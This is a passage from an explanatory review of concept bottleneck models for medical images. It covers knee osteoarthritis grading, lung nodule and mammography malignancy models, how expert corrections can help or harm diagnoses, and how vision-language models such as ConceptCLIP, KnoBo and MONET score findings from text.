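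| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck (λ = 1) | 0.418 | 0.543 |

The bottleneck did not make the grades less accurate, and two of the three versions were slightly more accurate than the standard network. The multi-task network got most of the same improvement from the same concept labels without a bottleneck, which suggests that the labels helped more than making the grade depend on the predicted concepts did. The labels also reduced the number of images needed, since a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the images matched the standard network trained on all of them.

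In the last column, linear probes fitted to the standard network after training missed the experts' labels by 0.68 standard deviations, against about 0.53 for the bottlenecks. The probes recovered a little over half of the variance in those labels, and the bottlenecks about 70%. The standard network had therefore learned a good deal about spurs and narrowing without any concept labels. But a researcher would not learn from even a very accurate probe how to change what the network encodes about narrowing without changing anything else.

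To simulate a helpful radiologist, Koh and colleagues replaced concept scores with the values recorded in the dataset. They corrected the concepts in the same order for every knee, starting with the one whose correction had improved grades the most on a separate set of images. Correcting two concepts cut the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent bottleneck was slightly worse than the others, but it did best with all ten concepts corrected. This is what one would expect if f adapts to the quirks of g in the other two schemes.

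In a joint bottleneck with λ = 0.01, by contrast, replacing the scores with the true values made the grades slightly worse. Training had put so little weight on the concepts that the scores matched them poorly, so the true values were the wrong inputs for f. This model has the same structure as the others, which guarantees that its grade depends entirely on ten scores labelled with clinical findings. But the scores correspond to those findings only if training gives the concept labels enough weight.

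Accuracy alone doesn't predict how well corrections will work either. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small three-layer network f with a single weighted sum, the predicted grades and concepts were about as accurate as before, but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

They also tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, and the bottleneck increased the error rate. The standard network got 17.5% of species wrong, the joint bottleneck 19.9%, and the other two about 24%. Corrections helped most in the independent model, whose f had learned from yes-or-no values. In the other two, f received raw scores with no fixed value for "yes" or "no", so the researchers made corrections by entering an unusually high or low score from the training data. This worked for the sequential model but not for the joint one.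 Giving f probabilities between 0 and 1 made corrections work in the joint model, but raised its error without corrections to 22.4%.

### Why knees are a favourable case

Radiologists assign the Kellgren–Lawrence grade from the same findings that the bottleneck uses as concepts. According to *Osteoarthritis*, a 2026 review, grade 2 means definite bone spurs with minimal narrowing and no significant sclerosis. Grade 4 means very large spurs, a severely narrowed or vanished joint space and severe sclerosis. A list of concepts that covers all three findings leaves out little that could affect the grade, so f mainly has to recover a scoring rule that radiologists already follow. A biopsy result isn't defined by imaging findings in this way, because whether a lung nodule is cancer depends on its cells, and the spikes on its border are only a clue.

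The way the study collected its labels also ties the concepts to the grade. Apart from narrowing, it recorded the findings only for people who had reached grade 2 on the original scale in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everybody else. A row of zeros therefore often means that a radiologist had already judged both knees to be below grade 2, which tells f a lot about the answer. (It also explains why they merged the two lowest grades, since the findings could not separate most of those knees.)

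The corrections were also favourable because they always matched the record, which for spurs and sclerosis came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues think a radiologist and a bottleneck together might outperform either alone, but say showing this would take more careful studies with people.

### Bottlenecks for lung nodules

Most concept models for lung nodules learn from LIDC-IDRI, the public CT collection that Shen and colleagues used. Radiologists rated the appearance of its nodules on scales described in *Proto-Caps*, a 2025 paper on a method that predicts malignancy from those ratings. Spiculation and lobulation run from 1 (none) to 5 (marked), and margin from 1 (poorly defined) to 5 (sharp). The malignancy label is also a radiologist's rating, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly suspicious).

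Four networks from August and September 2026 use these ratings in different ways. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) predicts malignancy from eight concept scores and the nodule's size. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) uses only seven concept scores, one of them for large size. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) adds a side channel to the concept scores. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (Narayanan, 2026) trains a multi-task network with separate outputs for malignancy, spiculation and lobulation.

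The four studies measured concept accuracy differently. R² is the share of the variation in the radiologists' ratings that the scores account for. Weighted kappa measures agreement on an ordered scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Network | Side channel | AUROC for malignancy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tushar and colleagues | No | 0.86; 0.72–0.73 on outside data | R² from about 0 to 0.24 |
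| Ma and Gilhuijs | No | 0.76 | Average AUROC 0.64 |
| Ali and colleagues | Yes | 0.94; 0.79 on outside data | Weighted kappa from 0.19 to 0.57 |
| Narayanan | Separate outputs | 0.56 | Limited |

The malignancy figures can't be used to rank the models because the tasks differed. Tushar and colleagues tested on nodules from lung cancer screening datasets, using the malignancy labels supplied with those datasets. The other three groups predicted radiologists' malignancy ratings and left out nodules with intermediate ratings, which makes the task easier. Ali and colleagues left out 1,558 of 2,664 nodules for this reason.

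Narayanan found no clear benefit from the extra labels. Adding spiculation and lobulation changed the AUROC from 0.552 to 0.558 (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.087 to 0.090). Both networks were small, trained for only five passes through the data, and did barely better than chance, so the result is weak evidence about concept labels in general. The study does illustrate the multi-task design, in which each output is its own weighted sum of 64 shared features, so editing the spiculation output cannot change the malignancy output.

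Tushar and colleagues trained the two parts of their model in sequence, each on a different dataset. They took two large CT networks that other researchers had trained, left them unchanged, and fitted weighted sums of their features to the radiologists' ratings of 2,610 LIDC-IDRI nodules. They then used the resulting scores to train a malignancy model on 5,302 nodules from a screening trial. Developers can build a bottleneck this way for images that nobody has labelled with concepts, provided the concept scores remain valid on the new images.

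The concept scores were weak to begin with. One of the CT networks produces 4,096 features per nodule, enough to fit the ratings of the training nodules almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. On nodules left out of the fitting, R² was highest for subtlety, at 0.24. It was 0.17 for spiculation and near zero for calcification. For comparison, the concept scores in the knee experiment correspond to an R² of roughly 0.7.

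Nodule size accounted for nearly all of this model's performance. Size alone reached an AUROC of 0.86 on the screening trial and 0.73 on the outside data, within a point of the full model. Moving the lobulation score from low to high raised the predicted risk by 4 to 7 percentage points on average, and the same change in spiculation raised it by 3. The model is transparent in that anyone can split a prediction into contributions from size and from each concept, but for most nodules the split would mainly show that larger ones are more suspicious. The model outperformed a direct classifier that used the same CT features, which reached 0.60 and 0.67 on the outside data, but that classifier did not receive the nodule's size.

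### Fewer labels, and what corrections add

The main burden of these models is the expert time they require, and Ma and Gilhuijs tried to reduce it. In their main comparison, only one patient in ten had concept labels. For the rest, they used the known frequency of each concept among benign and malignant cases. If 60% of malignant masses have a spiculated margin, for instance, training pushes the average spiculation score of the unlabelled malignant masses towards 0.6. They also set each concept's starting weight in f based on how much more often cases with that concept turn out malignant. They tested lung nodules, as well as masses and calcifications (small calcium deposits) on mammograms.

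At this level of labelling, compared with a standard joint bottleneck, their method raised the average AUROC for concepts from 0.60 to 0.64 for nodules, from 0.62 to 0.74 for masses and from 0.65 to 0.79 for calcifications. Setting the starting weights contributed most to these gains. The frequencies came from the labels of all the training patients, so a hospital would need such statistics before it could save labelling work.

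Diagnostic accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the concept scores. Across tests in which 0% to 20% of patients had concept labels, the standard bottleneck averaged an AUROC of 0.819 for diagnosing masses but only 0.585 for its concept scores, not far above chance. The improved model had much better concept scores, at 0.716, but almost the same diagnostic accuracy, at 0.825. Both models compute the diagnosis from scores named after radiological findings. In the standard bottleneck, those scores evidently helped separate malignant from benign masses even though they didn't measure the findings very well.

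Ma and Gilhuijs then replaced every wrong concept prediction with its recorded label:

| Type of finding | AUROC before correction | AUROC after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mammographic masses | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Mammographic calcifications | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| Lung nodules | 0.764 | 0.903 |

The large gain for nodules resembles the knee result, probably for the same reason. The radiologists who rated the concepts also rated the malignancy, so their concept ratings reflect much of their overall judgment of the nodule. In the mammography collection, which records diagnoses, even perfect concept labels added only one to three points. The test also assumes that somebody knows which predictions are wrong, but a doctor using the model would have to work that out from the image.

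### How much does a side channel bypass?

Ali and colleagues compute one malignancy score from general image features and another from the concepts, and add them together:

l = l_image + w × l_concept

Training sets the weight w, and a standard conversion turns l into a probability. In the most direct test of whether the named findings matter, the concept scores of all 158 test nodules were replaced with zeros, average values, the scores of other nodules, or values from the radiologists' ratings, while everything else stayed fixed. None of these changes altered a single diagnosis. The largest average change in probability was a quarter of a percentage point, and the average change with the radiologists' ratings was 0.03 points.

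A doctor could therefore correct every finding without changing the diagnosis. In practice, this network behaves like a multi-task network, although its architecture connects the concepts to the diagnosis. Ali and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and describe the concepts mainly as an aid to training. Their comparisons on 162 validation nodules support this. The full network reached an AUROC of 0.952, and a version trained without concept labels reached 0.906. A version that kept the labels in training but diagnosed from the image features alone reached 0.953.

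The researchers also trained a version that diagnosed from the concept scores alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.944, less than one point below the full network. That is a small loss for a diagnosis that does depend on the findings. The difference looked larger at the setting they chose to catch at least 90% of malignant nodules, where the concept-only version raised false alarms on 22 of 114 benign nodules and the full network on 12. Those figures come from one training run, and the researchers did not test the concept-only version by replacing its scores.

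Some side channels leave the findings with influence over the diagnosis. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) grades knee X-rays from 50 measurements of narrowing, spurs and sclerosis. One classifier uses the measurements alone, and another combines them with features taken directly from the image. On 1,656 test images, weighted kappa was 0.63 for the measurements alone and 0.84 with the image features added, so the side channel improved performance far more than it did for the lung nodules. The measurements varied in accuracy. Those of joint width agreed well with manual ones, but the spur grades had an average kappa of only 0.38, and sclerosis detection reached an AUROC of 0.61.

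Irfan and colleagues then blanked out the narrowing measurements in the combined classifier. The share of grade 4 knees it recognized fell from 88% to zero, and the share of grade 3 knees fell from 76% to 19%, while the results for early grades stayed about the same. Blanking the spur or sclerosis measurements changed the overall kappa by less than 0.01. So of the three named findings, the grade depends heavily on narrowing and hardly at all on spurs or sclerosis, which a diagram of the network would not show.

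However, tests that delete concept scores can overstate how much a diagnosis depends on them. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) set high concept scores to zero in a network for ultrasound images. At the most extreme setting, the AUROC for the diagnosis fell from 0.867 to 0.702. The diagnosis clearly relies on those scores, but some of the drop may come from the unusual inputs that deletion creates, such as scores describing a tumour with almost no features.

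### When a correction makes the diagnosis worse

Correcting one wrong score can increase the error even in a model that works as intended. In the invented knee example, the scores were 2 for narrowing and 1 for spurs, which gave a grade of 1.6. Suppose the true values are 1 and 2, so the right grade is 1.4. The two mistakes partly cancel out, leaving an error of 0.2. If a radiologist corrects only the narrowing score, the grade becomes 1.0 and the error doubles to 0.4. Correcting the spurs score as well removes the error.

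Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call this partial intervention harm. For a set S of corrected concepts, they define the harm as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the average error after correcting those concepts and R(∅) the average error with no corrections. A positive value means that the corrections did damage on average. Doctors will rarely check every concept, so partial corrections are the realistic case. Verghese and colleagues found that training a model to do well when all its concepts are correct does not reliably prevent harm along the way. They therefore added a penalty for every step at which correcting one more concept increases the error, and harmful sequences of corrections became much rarer.

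A model can also look safe to correct because it barely responds. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, separated harm from help on three collections of breast ultrasound images. Two specialists had labelled each image with six groups of findings from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging, and a more senior one had settled their disagreements. For every correction, the researchers recorded whether the error in the diagnosis rose or fell, and by how much. They averaged the increases and decreases separately:

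error after correction = error before + harm − help

One study compared two ways of preparing a model for corrections, one that minimizes the average error over possible corrections and one that minimizes the worst. Both models started with the same predictions, so that any difference would come from how they responded to corrections. Worst-case training reduced the harm from corrections in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced the help even more, so the corrected diagnoses were always worse than with average-error training. When each model was trained and tested on the same collection, the loss of help was about twice the reduction in harm. A model that ignored corrections completely, as the network of Ali and colleagues very nearly does, would have a perfect harm score of zero.

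Lai and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the step-by-step penalty on bird photographs, using 80 different sets of concepts. The penalty lowered the worst harm in all 80, as Verghese and colleagues had reported. But it also lowered the probability the models gave the right species in all 80, and most of that drop was present before any corrections. Because harm is measured relative to the uncorrected prediction, a worse starting prediction makes corrections look safer.

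The ultrasound result may not hold for better models. On the largest of the three collections, the concept predictions were less accurate than always guessing the most common value, and worst-case training did extra harm only where concept predictions were poor. A separate test on 146 reserved cases found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

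## Can language replace expert concept labels?

The knee and lung nodule bottlenecks learned to score findings from labels that experts had recorded for each image. Few hospitals have such labels, but hospitals do have written reports, and medicine has textbooks and millions of articles with captioned pictures. Several groups now use this text, and models trained on it, to choose which findings a diagnosis network should score and to produce the scores. How well this works depends on the kind of finding, and is hard to measure because experts often disagree about what an image shows.

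### Few labels, and experts who disagree

For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of moles and melanomas, choosing the features that explained each diagnosis and marking where they were. One dermatologist annotated every image, and the others annotated 200 to 300 lesions each. The annotations covered only two diagnoses. The dermatologists knew each diagnosis beforehand, so they may have been more likely to call a borderline pattern "atypical" in a confirmed melanoma.

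According to *Derm1M* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), SkinCon is the largest dermatology dataset made for concept labels, with 4,346 images and 48 concepts. Many of those concepts have hardly any data. *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) kept only the 18 concepts that had a value in at least 1% of the images.

Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, measured how far dermatologists agree. Five of them looked at the same 200 magnified photographs of skin lesions, about half of them melanomas, without knowing the diagnoses. The measure was a version of kappa for several readers:

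κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The readers agreed best on shiny white streaks, with a kappa of 0.55. Kappa was 0.42 for an atypical pigment network and 0.35 for a blue-white veil (a hazy blue area, another classic sign of melanoma). For structureless brown areas it was 0.05, barely better than chance. Experience helps somewhat. *Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers*, which studied a different way of imaging skin, found that experienced readers agreed more than novices on all ten features tested.

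Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when nearly every image has the finding, because chance agreement is then high. In *Independent Multicentre Validation of the ‘Six‐Point’ Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, a study of precancerous tissue from the mouth, readers agreed completely on unusually dark nuclei in 91% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33. For dividing cells in the upper layers, they agreed completely in only 28% of cases, so agreement was low even before correcting for chance.

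Disagreement between experts also limits how high a network can score. Suppose that half of all images show a finding and that every expert mislabels a random 20% of them. Two experts would then agree on 68% of the images, which gives a kappa of 0.36, close to the figure for the blue-white veil. A network that was always right would reach an AUROC of only 0.80 against one expert's labels. Real mistakes are not random, so this is a rough guide, but an AUROC of 0.70 against one expert's labels may understate the network's accuracy.

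### Placing images and text in one space

Contrastive image-text training needs only images that come with text. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on ordinary pictures and their captions. Medical versions learn from journal figures or from scans and their reports. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length, so both lists can be treated as directions in the same space. Training adjusts the networks so that an image's direction is close to that of its own text and far from those of other texts.

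Nie, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*, trained a model called ConceptCLIP with this loss:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(zᵢⱼ (t xᵢ · yⱼ − b))

Here n is the batch size, the number of image-text pairs processed together. The vectors xᵢ and yⱼ represent image i and text j. Both are scaled to length 1, so xᵢ · yⱼ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The factor zᵢⱼ is 1 if the text belongs to the image and −1 if it does not. Training also sets t and b, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

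For example, with t = 10 and b = 5, a true pair with a similarity of 0.8 adds only 0.05 to the sum. A false pair with a similarity of 0.7 adds 2.1, so training mostly pushes the false pair apart.

The loss sometimes wrongly counts a scan and another patient's report as a false pair. If two patients in a batch both have consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), each report may be largely true of the other patient's scan. ConceptCLIP's batches held up to 12,288 pairs, so this must happen often. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) trained similar models on chest X-rays and skin images in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*. They suspect that such models may take shortcuts, such as learning to tell patients apart instead of diseases.

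Another weakness is that the loss compares a whole text with a whole image. A model could connect the words "pleural effusion" with the tube that drains the fluid and still match most reports correctly. Nie and colleagues added a second loss to make the match more specific. Software tagged medical terms in 23 million figure captions, and training compared each term with every region of the picture, keeping the best match:

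S(image, text) = (1/w) Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ

where w is the number of terms in the text and Aᵢⱼ is a similarity score for region i and term j. Training raises S for true pairs and lowers it for false ones. Nobody marked the findings in the pictures, so the model has to infer their location from which terms and pictures occur together.

### From a phrase to a score

Suppose a developer wants a score for an irregular pigment network in a new photograph of a mole. With a trained model of this kind, the steps are:

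1. Put the photograph through the image network to get the vector x.
2. Put the phrase "irregular pigment network" through the text network to get p₊, and a phrase for its absence, such as "no irregular pigment network", to get p₋.
3. Compute the two cosine similarities, s₊ = x · p₊ / (|x| |p₊|) and s₋ = x · p₋ / (|x| |p₋|).
4. Convert the difference into a score between 0 and 1 with σ(t(s₊ − s₋)).

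If the similarities are 0.31 and 0.28 and t is 50, the score is σ(1.5), or 0.82. A similarity of 0.31 means little on its own, because a sharp, typical photograph of a mole might be fairly similar to every phrase about moles. Subtracting s₋ removes much of this general similarity. But the two phrases share most of their words, so their vectors may be close together, and then the score depends on a small difference between the similarities.

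Researchers call this zero-shot scoring because the model has had no labelled examples of the finding. The model also has no definition of it, only a short phrase, and the result depends on how the writers of its training captions used those words. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* defines an atypical network by lines that vary in colour, thickness and spacing, by asymmetrical distribution and by grey colour, each of which a dermatologist can check.

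### Building a bottleneck from text

In a label-free bottleneck, a language model lists phrases describing findings that might separate the diagnoses, and a vision-language model scores every image for each phrase. Developers then fit a weighted sum of the scores to the known diagnoses. LaBo ("Language in a Bottle") has a language model propose many candidate phrases, then selects a subset that helps classification. A post-hoc bottleneck adds a layer of concept scores to an already trained network. Its hybrid version adds an ordinary classifier's prediction to the bottleneck's, so it is a bottleneck with a side channel.

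These designs save all the concept labelling, but they constrain the diagnosis less than one might expect. If pₖ is the vector for phrase k, and wₖ its weight, the score for a diagnosis is

Σₖ wₖ (x · pₖ) = x · (Σₖ wₖ pₖ)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the image features, like the last layer of an ordinary network. The phrases restrict which weights are possible, but with enough different phrases almost no restriction remains, so a list of unrelated phrases might do nearly as well.

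Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024), in *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*, go further and drop the weighted sum. A vision-language model scores the findings, a threshold turns the scores into words, and a language model uses the words to choose between melanoma and mole. A doctor can therefore correct text instead of a number. With general-purpose CLIP or with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical articles, the system usually did poorly and often missed melanomas. With a model adapted to magnified skin images, it beat a conventional concept bottleneck by 1.5 to 8 percentage points on three datasets. In the sample prompt, however, the new lesion's description repeats the example mole's description word for word. If each diagnosis has its own stock description, choosing a description is nearly the same as choosing the diagnosis.

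**Concepts from the literature.** Yang and colleagues designed KnoBo (knowledge-enhanced bottleneck) to use concepts with a traceable origin. It starts with the names of the diagnoses and searches 5.5 million PubMed articles for passages about each. From the ten best passages, GPT-4 writes yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there lung collapse?", each with the sentence that supports it. GPT-4 also checks that each question is new and can be answered from an image. The questions become new search terms, and the process repeats until there are about 200 questions. The final list contains the 150 that image classifiers can answer most accurately.

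To train those classifiers, a smaller language model reads 2,000 radiology reports per question and marks whether each implies a yes. A simple classifier then learns to predict the mark from the X-ray. When Yang and colleagues used zero-shot scoring with CLIP-style similarities instead, average accuracy over all their tests fell from 73.7% to 69.9% for X-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% for skin images. The skin images had no reports, so GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, wrote descriptions for 56,590 of them. The labels for the skin findings therefore come from one model's reading of text that another model generated.

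KnoBo also uses a language model to guide the last layer. For each pair of finding and diagnosis, the language model supplies a sign s, which is +1 if the finding should make the diagnosis more likely and −1 if less likely. Training adds a penalty proportional to |tanh(w) − s|, which pulls each weight w towards the expected sign.

MONET ("medical concept retriever") also draws on the literature, but uses it to train the scoring model. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, its developers trained it contrastively on 105,550 pairs of skin images and texts from PubMed and textbooks. In *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, they propose using its scores to check datasets and other models, and to build interpretable models. According to the model description on AlphaNeural's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, board-certified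 dermatologists verified the scores, which were competitive with those of models trained on concept labels.

**Observations from reports.** In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) took the concept names directly from radiologists' sentences. They trained a model called ACT on CT scans and reports from 38,317 patients, and split the reports into 376,194 distinct observations. ACT computes how similar a new scan is to each observation. A separate language model has turned each observation into a vector, and ACT adds up these vectors, weighted by the similarities. A linear probe then uses the resulting vector of 5,120 numbers to predict conditions in the patient's health record.

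This is looser than a concept bottleneck, because none of the 5,120 numbers stands for one finding. To see what a probe relies on, Wu and colleagues looked for the observations whose directions matched it best. Across 221 conditions, only 97 different observations ranked first. A phrase about calcium in the aorta and the coronary arteries ranked first for 20 conditions, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Calcified arteries are more common in older people, so the phrase was probably a proxy for age. For 86 conditions, the researchers then restricted the list to observations that clinicians had specified as relevant evidence. The average AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.751, so the excluded observations had not been necessary.

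Experts enter these methods at very different points:

| Method | Source of the concept names | Source of the scores | What experts check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | A language model | Similarity to a phrase | No set step |
| KnoBo | A language model reading PubMed | Classifiers trained on text that a language model has labelled | Medical students rated a sample of the names |
| MONET | Dermatological terms | Similarity to a phrase | Dermatologists verified scores |
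| ACT | Radiology reports | Similarity to an observation | Clinicians specified the relevant evidence |

Concept labels can also be extracted from text that experts wrote, so the judgements still come from experts. SkinLex, a dataset from *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026), combines clinicians' labels with concepts that a language model extracted from expert-written texts. It is five times the size of SkinCon. The language model converts what an expert wrote into terms from a standard list, which is much easier than recognizing the finding in a photograph.

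### How well do the scores match expert labels?

Nie and colleagues compared zero-shot scores with the concept labels in five datasets. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Model | Skin (Derm7pt) | Skin (SkinCon) | Blood cells | Breast ultrasound | Chest CT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| PMC-CLIP | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
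| BiomedCLIP | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ConceptCLIP | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

General-purpose CLIP scores close to chance. PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP, trained on 1.6 million and 15 million image-text pairs from biomedical articles, score about five points higher. ConceptCLIP gains another six points and scores best on all five datasets. But even its scores are too low for a doctor to rely on it for judging whether a particular scan shows a particular finding.

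Nie and colleagues also built label-free bottlenecks from ConceptCLIP's similarities. For white blood cells, the similarities matched the named attributes with an AUROC of only 0.61, but the bottleneck classified the cells with an AUROC of 0.99. With general CLIP, the figures were 0.56 and 0.96. The similarities clearly contain a lot of information about the cells, but most of it can't be about the named attributes.

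Training on more text about a single specialty helps only a little. Yan and colleagues trained a family of models called DermLIP on over a million image-text pairs about skin disease, nearly half of them from YouTube videos. On expert labels from two datasets, one version reached an average AUROC of 0.731, which was 0.011 higher than MONET. All of that gain came from SkinCon. On Derm7pt, the two models scored 0.688 and 0.689, although DermLIP had about ten times as many training pairs. (MONET's larger image network may have made up for some of the difference.) ConceptCLIP scored 0.686 on the same dataset in its own test, so three models trained on very different text performed almost equally. Noisy labels may be part of the reason, since dermatologists disagree about some of Derm7pt's concepts, such as pigment networks and veils.

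Results are worst for small details of tumours. Ma and Gilhuijs tested one model trained on mammograms and their reports, and another trained on chest CT scans and their reports. The models' average AUROCs were around 0.50 for the shape and margin of breast masses, the pattern of calcifications and the appearance of lung nodules, compared with 0.64 to 0.79 for Ma and Gilhuijs's own bottleneck. Ma and Gilhuijs note that models trained on image-report pairs mostly learn organ-level information.

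ACT does better, mainly on findings that take up a lot of space. Its average zero-shot AUROC was 0.749 for 18 chest findings in scans from one of its training collections, and between 0.675 and 0.689 in outside collections. It reached 0.86 for consolidation and 0.85 for bowel obstruction. Where experts had outlined the findings, Wu and colleagues compared the score with the outlined volume. The correlation was 0.58 for consolidation but only 0.17 for lung nodules, so a high nodule score is a poor guide to the nodule's size. For one set of outside results, the researchers took the reference labels from radiology reports, so those figures measure how well the scores predict what a radiologist wrote, which can differ from what is in the scan.

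### A review of 300 generated concepts

In a separate check, two medical students reviewed 300 of KnoBo's concept names, 30 for each combination of five knowledge sources and two kinds of image. They rated each concept from 1 to 4 on its relevance to diagnosis and on how well one could verify it from the image. Average relevance was high, between 3.67 and 3.93, but average verifiability was lower, between 2.70 and 3.33.

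The students sorted the failures into three types:

- Irrelevant concepts, which aren't essential to the diagnosis. One example asked whether a skin lesion was on the surface of the arms or legs.
- Concepts that nobody could see in a single image, such as whether a lesion had changed in size over time, or whether consolidation was getting worse.
- Repeated concepts. One list asked about ground-glass opacity (a hazy area in the lung) and again about ground-glass opacity in both lungs. Another asked about regular margins, irregular borders and an irregular shape.

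Yang and colleagues give examples of each type but no counts. The instructions to GPT-4 required concepts that are visible in the image, and a second check screened for this, but some that are not visible still remained. Drawing concepts from medical literature did not solve the problem either. For X-rays, concepts that GPT-4 listed without any documents scored 3.03 for verifiability, and those from PubMed scored 2.77.

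An image classifier will score a concept even when a single image can't show it. For example, radiologists write "worsening consolidation" after comparing a scan with an earlier one. The language model marks such reports as positive, and the classifier then learns whatever features of the newer scan correlate with that phrase, perhaps just the extent of the consolidation. The score may well help the diagnosis, but it doesn't measure worsening. When two concepts mean nearly the same thing, correcting only one will change the diagnosis less than it should, as when a doctor corrects "irregular borders" but not "irregular shape."

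The students rated the concept names but not the 150 scores, so their review can't show whether a well-chosen concept has an accurate score.

### When the hospital or the patients change

Yang and colleagues built KnoBo mainly to avoid a familiar failure, in which a network learns to recognize the hospital or the type of patient instead of the disease. They created ten tests in which this shortcut works perfectly on the training images but gives wrong answers on the test images. One test used images of skin lesions from two hospitals, in Barcelona and Vienna. In the training images, all the benign lesions came from one hospital and all the malignant ones from the other. In the test images, the hospitals were swapped. Each test has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The table compares KnoBo with a network that had the same pre-training but whose features could all be adjusted.

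| Images | What was swapped | Network before swap | Network after | KnoBo before swap | KnoBo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Source of the images | 99.9% | 0.1% | 91.6% | 52.3% |
| Chest X-ray | Age | 97.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% | 38.8% |
| Chest X-ray | Sex | 97.0% | 30.9% | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| Chest X-ray | Race | 89.4% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| Skin lesion | Hospital | 99.2% | 10.0% | 88.2% | 77.5% |
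| Skin lesion | Skin colour | 96.9% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 75.8% |

An accuracy of 0.1% means that the network had learned to recognize the source of the X-ray and almost nothing else. KnoBo did far better, especially for sex, race and the two skin hospitals. But after the swap, its accuracy was at chance level for the source of the X-rays and below chance for age. Since it did worse than guessing for age, it must have picked up the patient's age through scores named after X-ray findings.

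Named concepts did not protect the other models. Across the five X-ray tests, average accuracy after the swap was 34.8% for LaBo and 30.6% for the hybrid post-hoc bottleneck, compared with 30.7% for a linear probe without concepts. KnoBo reached 58.8%. Yang and colleagues also trained a control model on KnoBo's concept labels but let it diagnose directly from image features, and it reached 55.1%. For X-rays, then, most of the protection came from learning what the reports describe, and passing the diagnosis through named scores added little. The bottleneck itself contributed more for skin lesions, where KnoBo reached 70.5%, the control 59.1% and the linear probe 52.1%.

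These tests are deliberately extreme, since no real hospital sends only malignant lesions. On ten datasets with ordinary random splits, KnoBo scored 73.1% for X-rays, against 73.8% for the best conventional model, and 78.1% for skin lesions, against 84.3%. Whether a hospital would gain from this trade-off depends on how much its patients and scanners differ from the training data, which these experiments did not measure.

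### What the scores are good enough for

Weak scores can still be useful for describing large groups of images. Nie and colleagues used ConceptCLIP to mark findings in chest X-rays from people with and without tuberculosis, then subtracted one group's share of marked images from the other's. Cavities, consolidation and swollen lymph nodes were marked more often in the tuberculosis group, as a radiologist would expect. Using many images largely cancels out random errors but not systematic ones, so if the two groups came from different hospitals, a difference between scanners could be mistaken for a difference in disease.

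The scores can also save experts time when they search for examples to label. Wu and colleagues had ACT rank sets of 64 scans by how well they matched a finding. On chest scans, the correct scan was among the top ten 47% of the time, compared with 16% for a random order. An expert who needs 200 examples of a rare finding would have to review far fewer scans this way, although the examples would lean towards cases the model already recognizes.

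For a single patient, zero-shot scores are mostly too inaccurate to replace an expert's reading. At an AUROC of 0.65, even the best cut-off classifies only about 61% of images correctly, assuming that half the images show the finding and that the scores for images with and without it follow bell curves of equal width. A list of ten such findings beside a diagnosis would contain about four mistakes on average. Zero-shot scores are more accurate for large, diffuse findings such as consolidation and less accurate for the margins of small tumours.

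Labels generated by a language model also cannot show whether a score measures the concept it is named after. A high AUROC against those labels may only mean that the classifier and the language model make the same mistakes. To test a "spiculation" score, a developer still needs nodules that radiologists have examined for spiculation, preferably with several radiologists per nodule, to distinguish the classifier's errors from disagreements among radiologists.

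## Do the concept scores mean what their names say?

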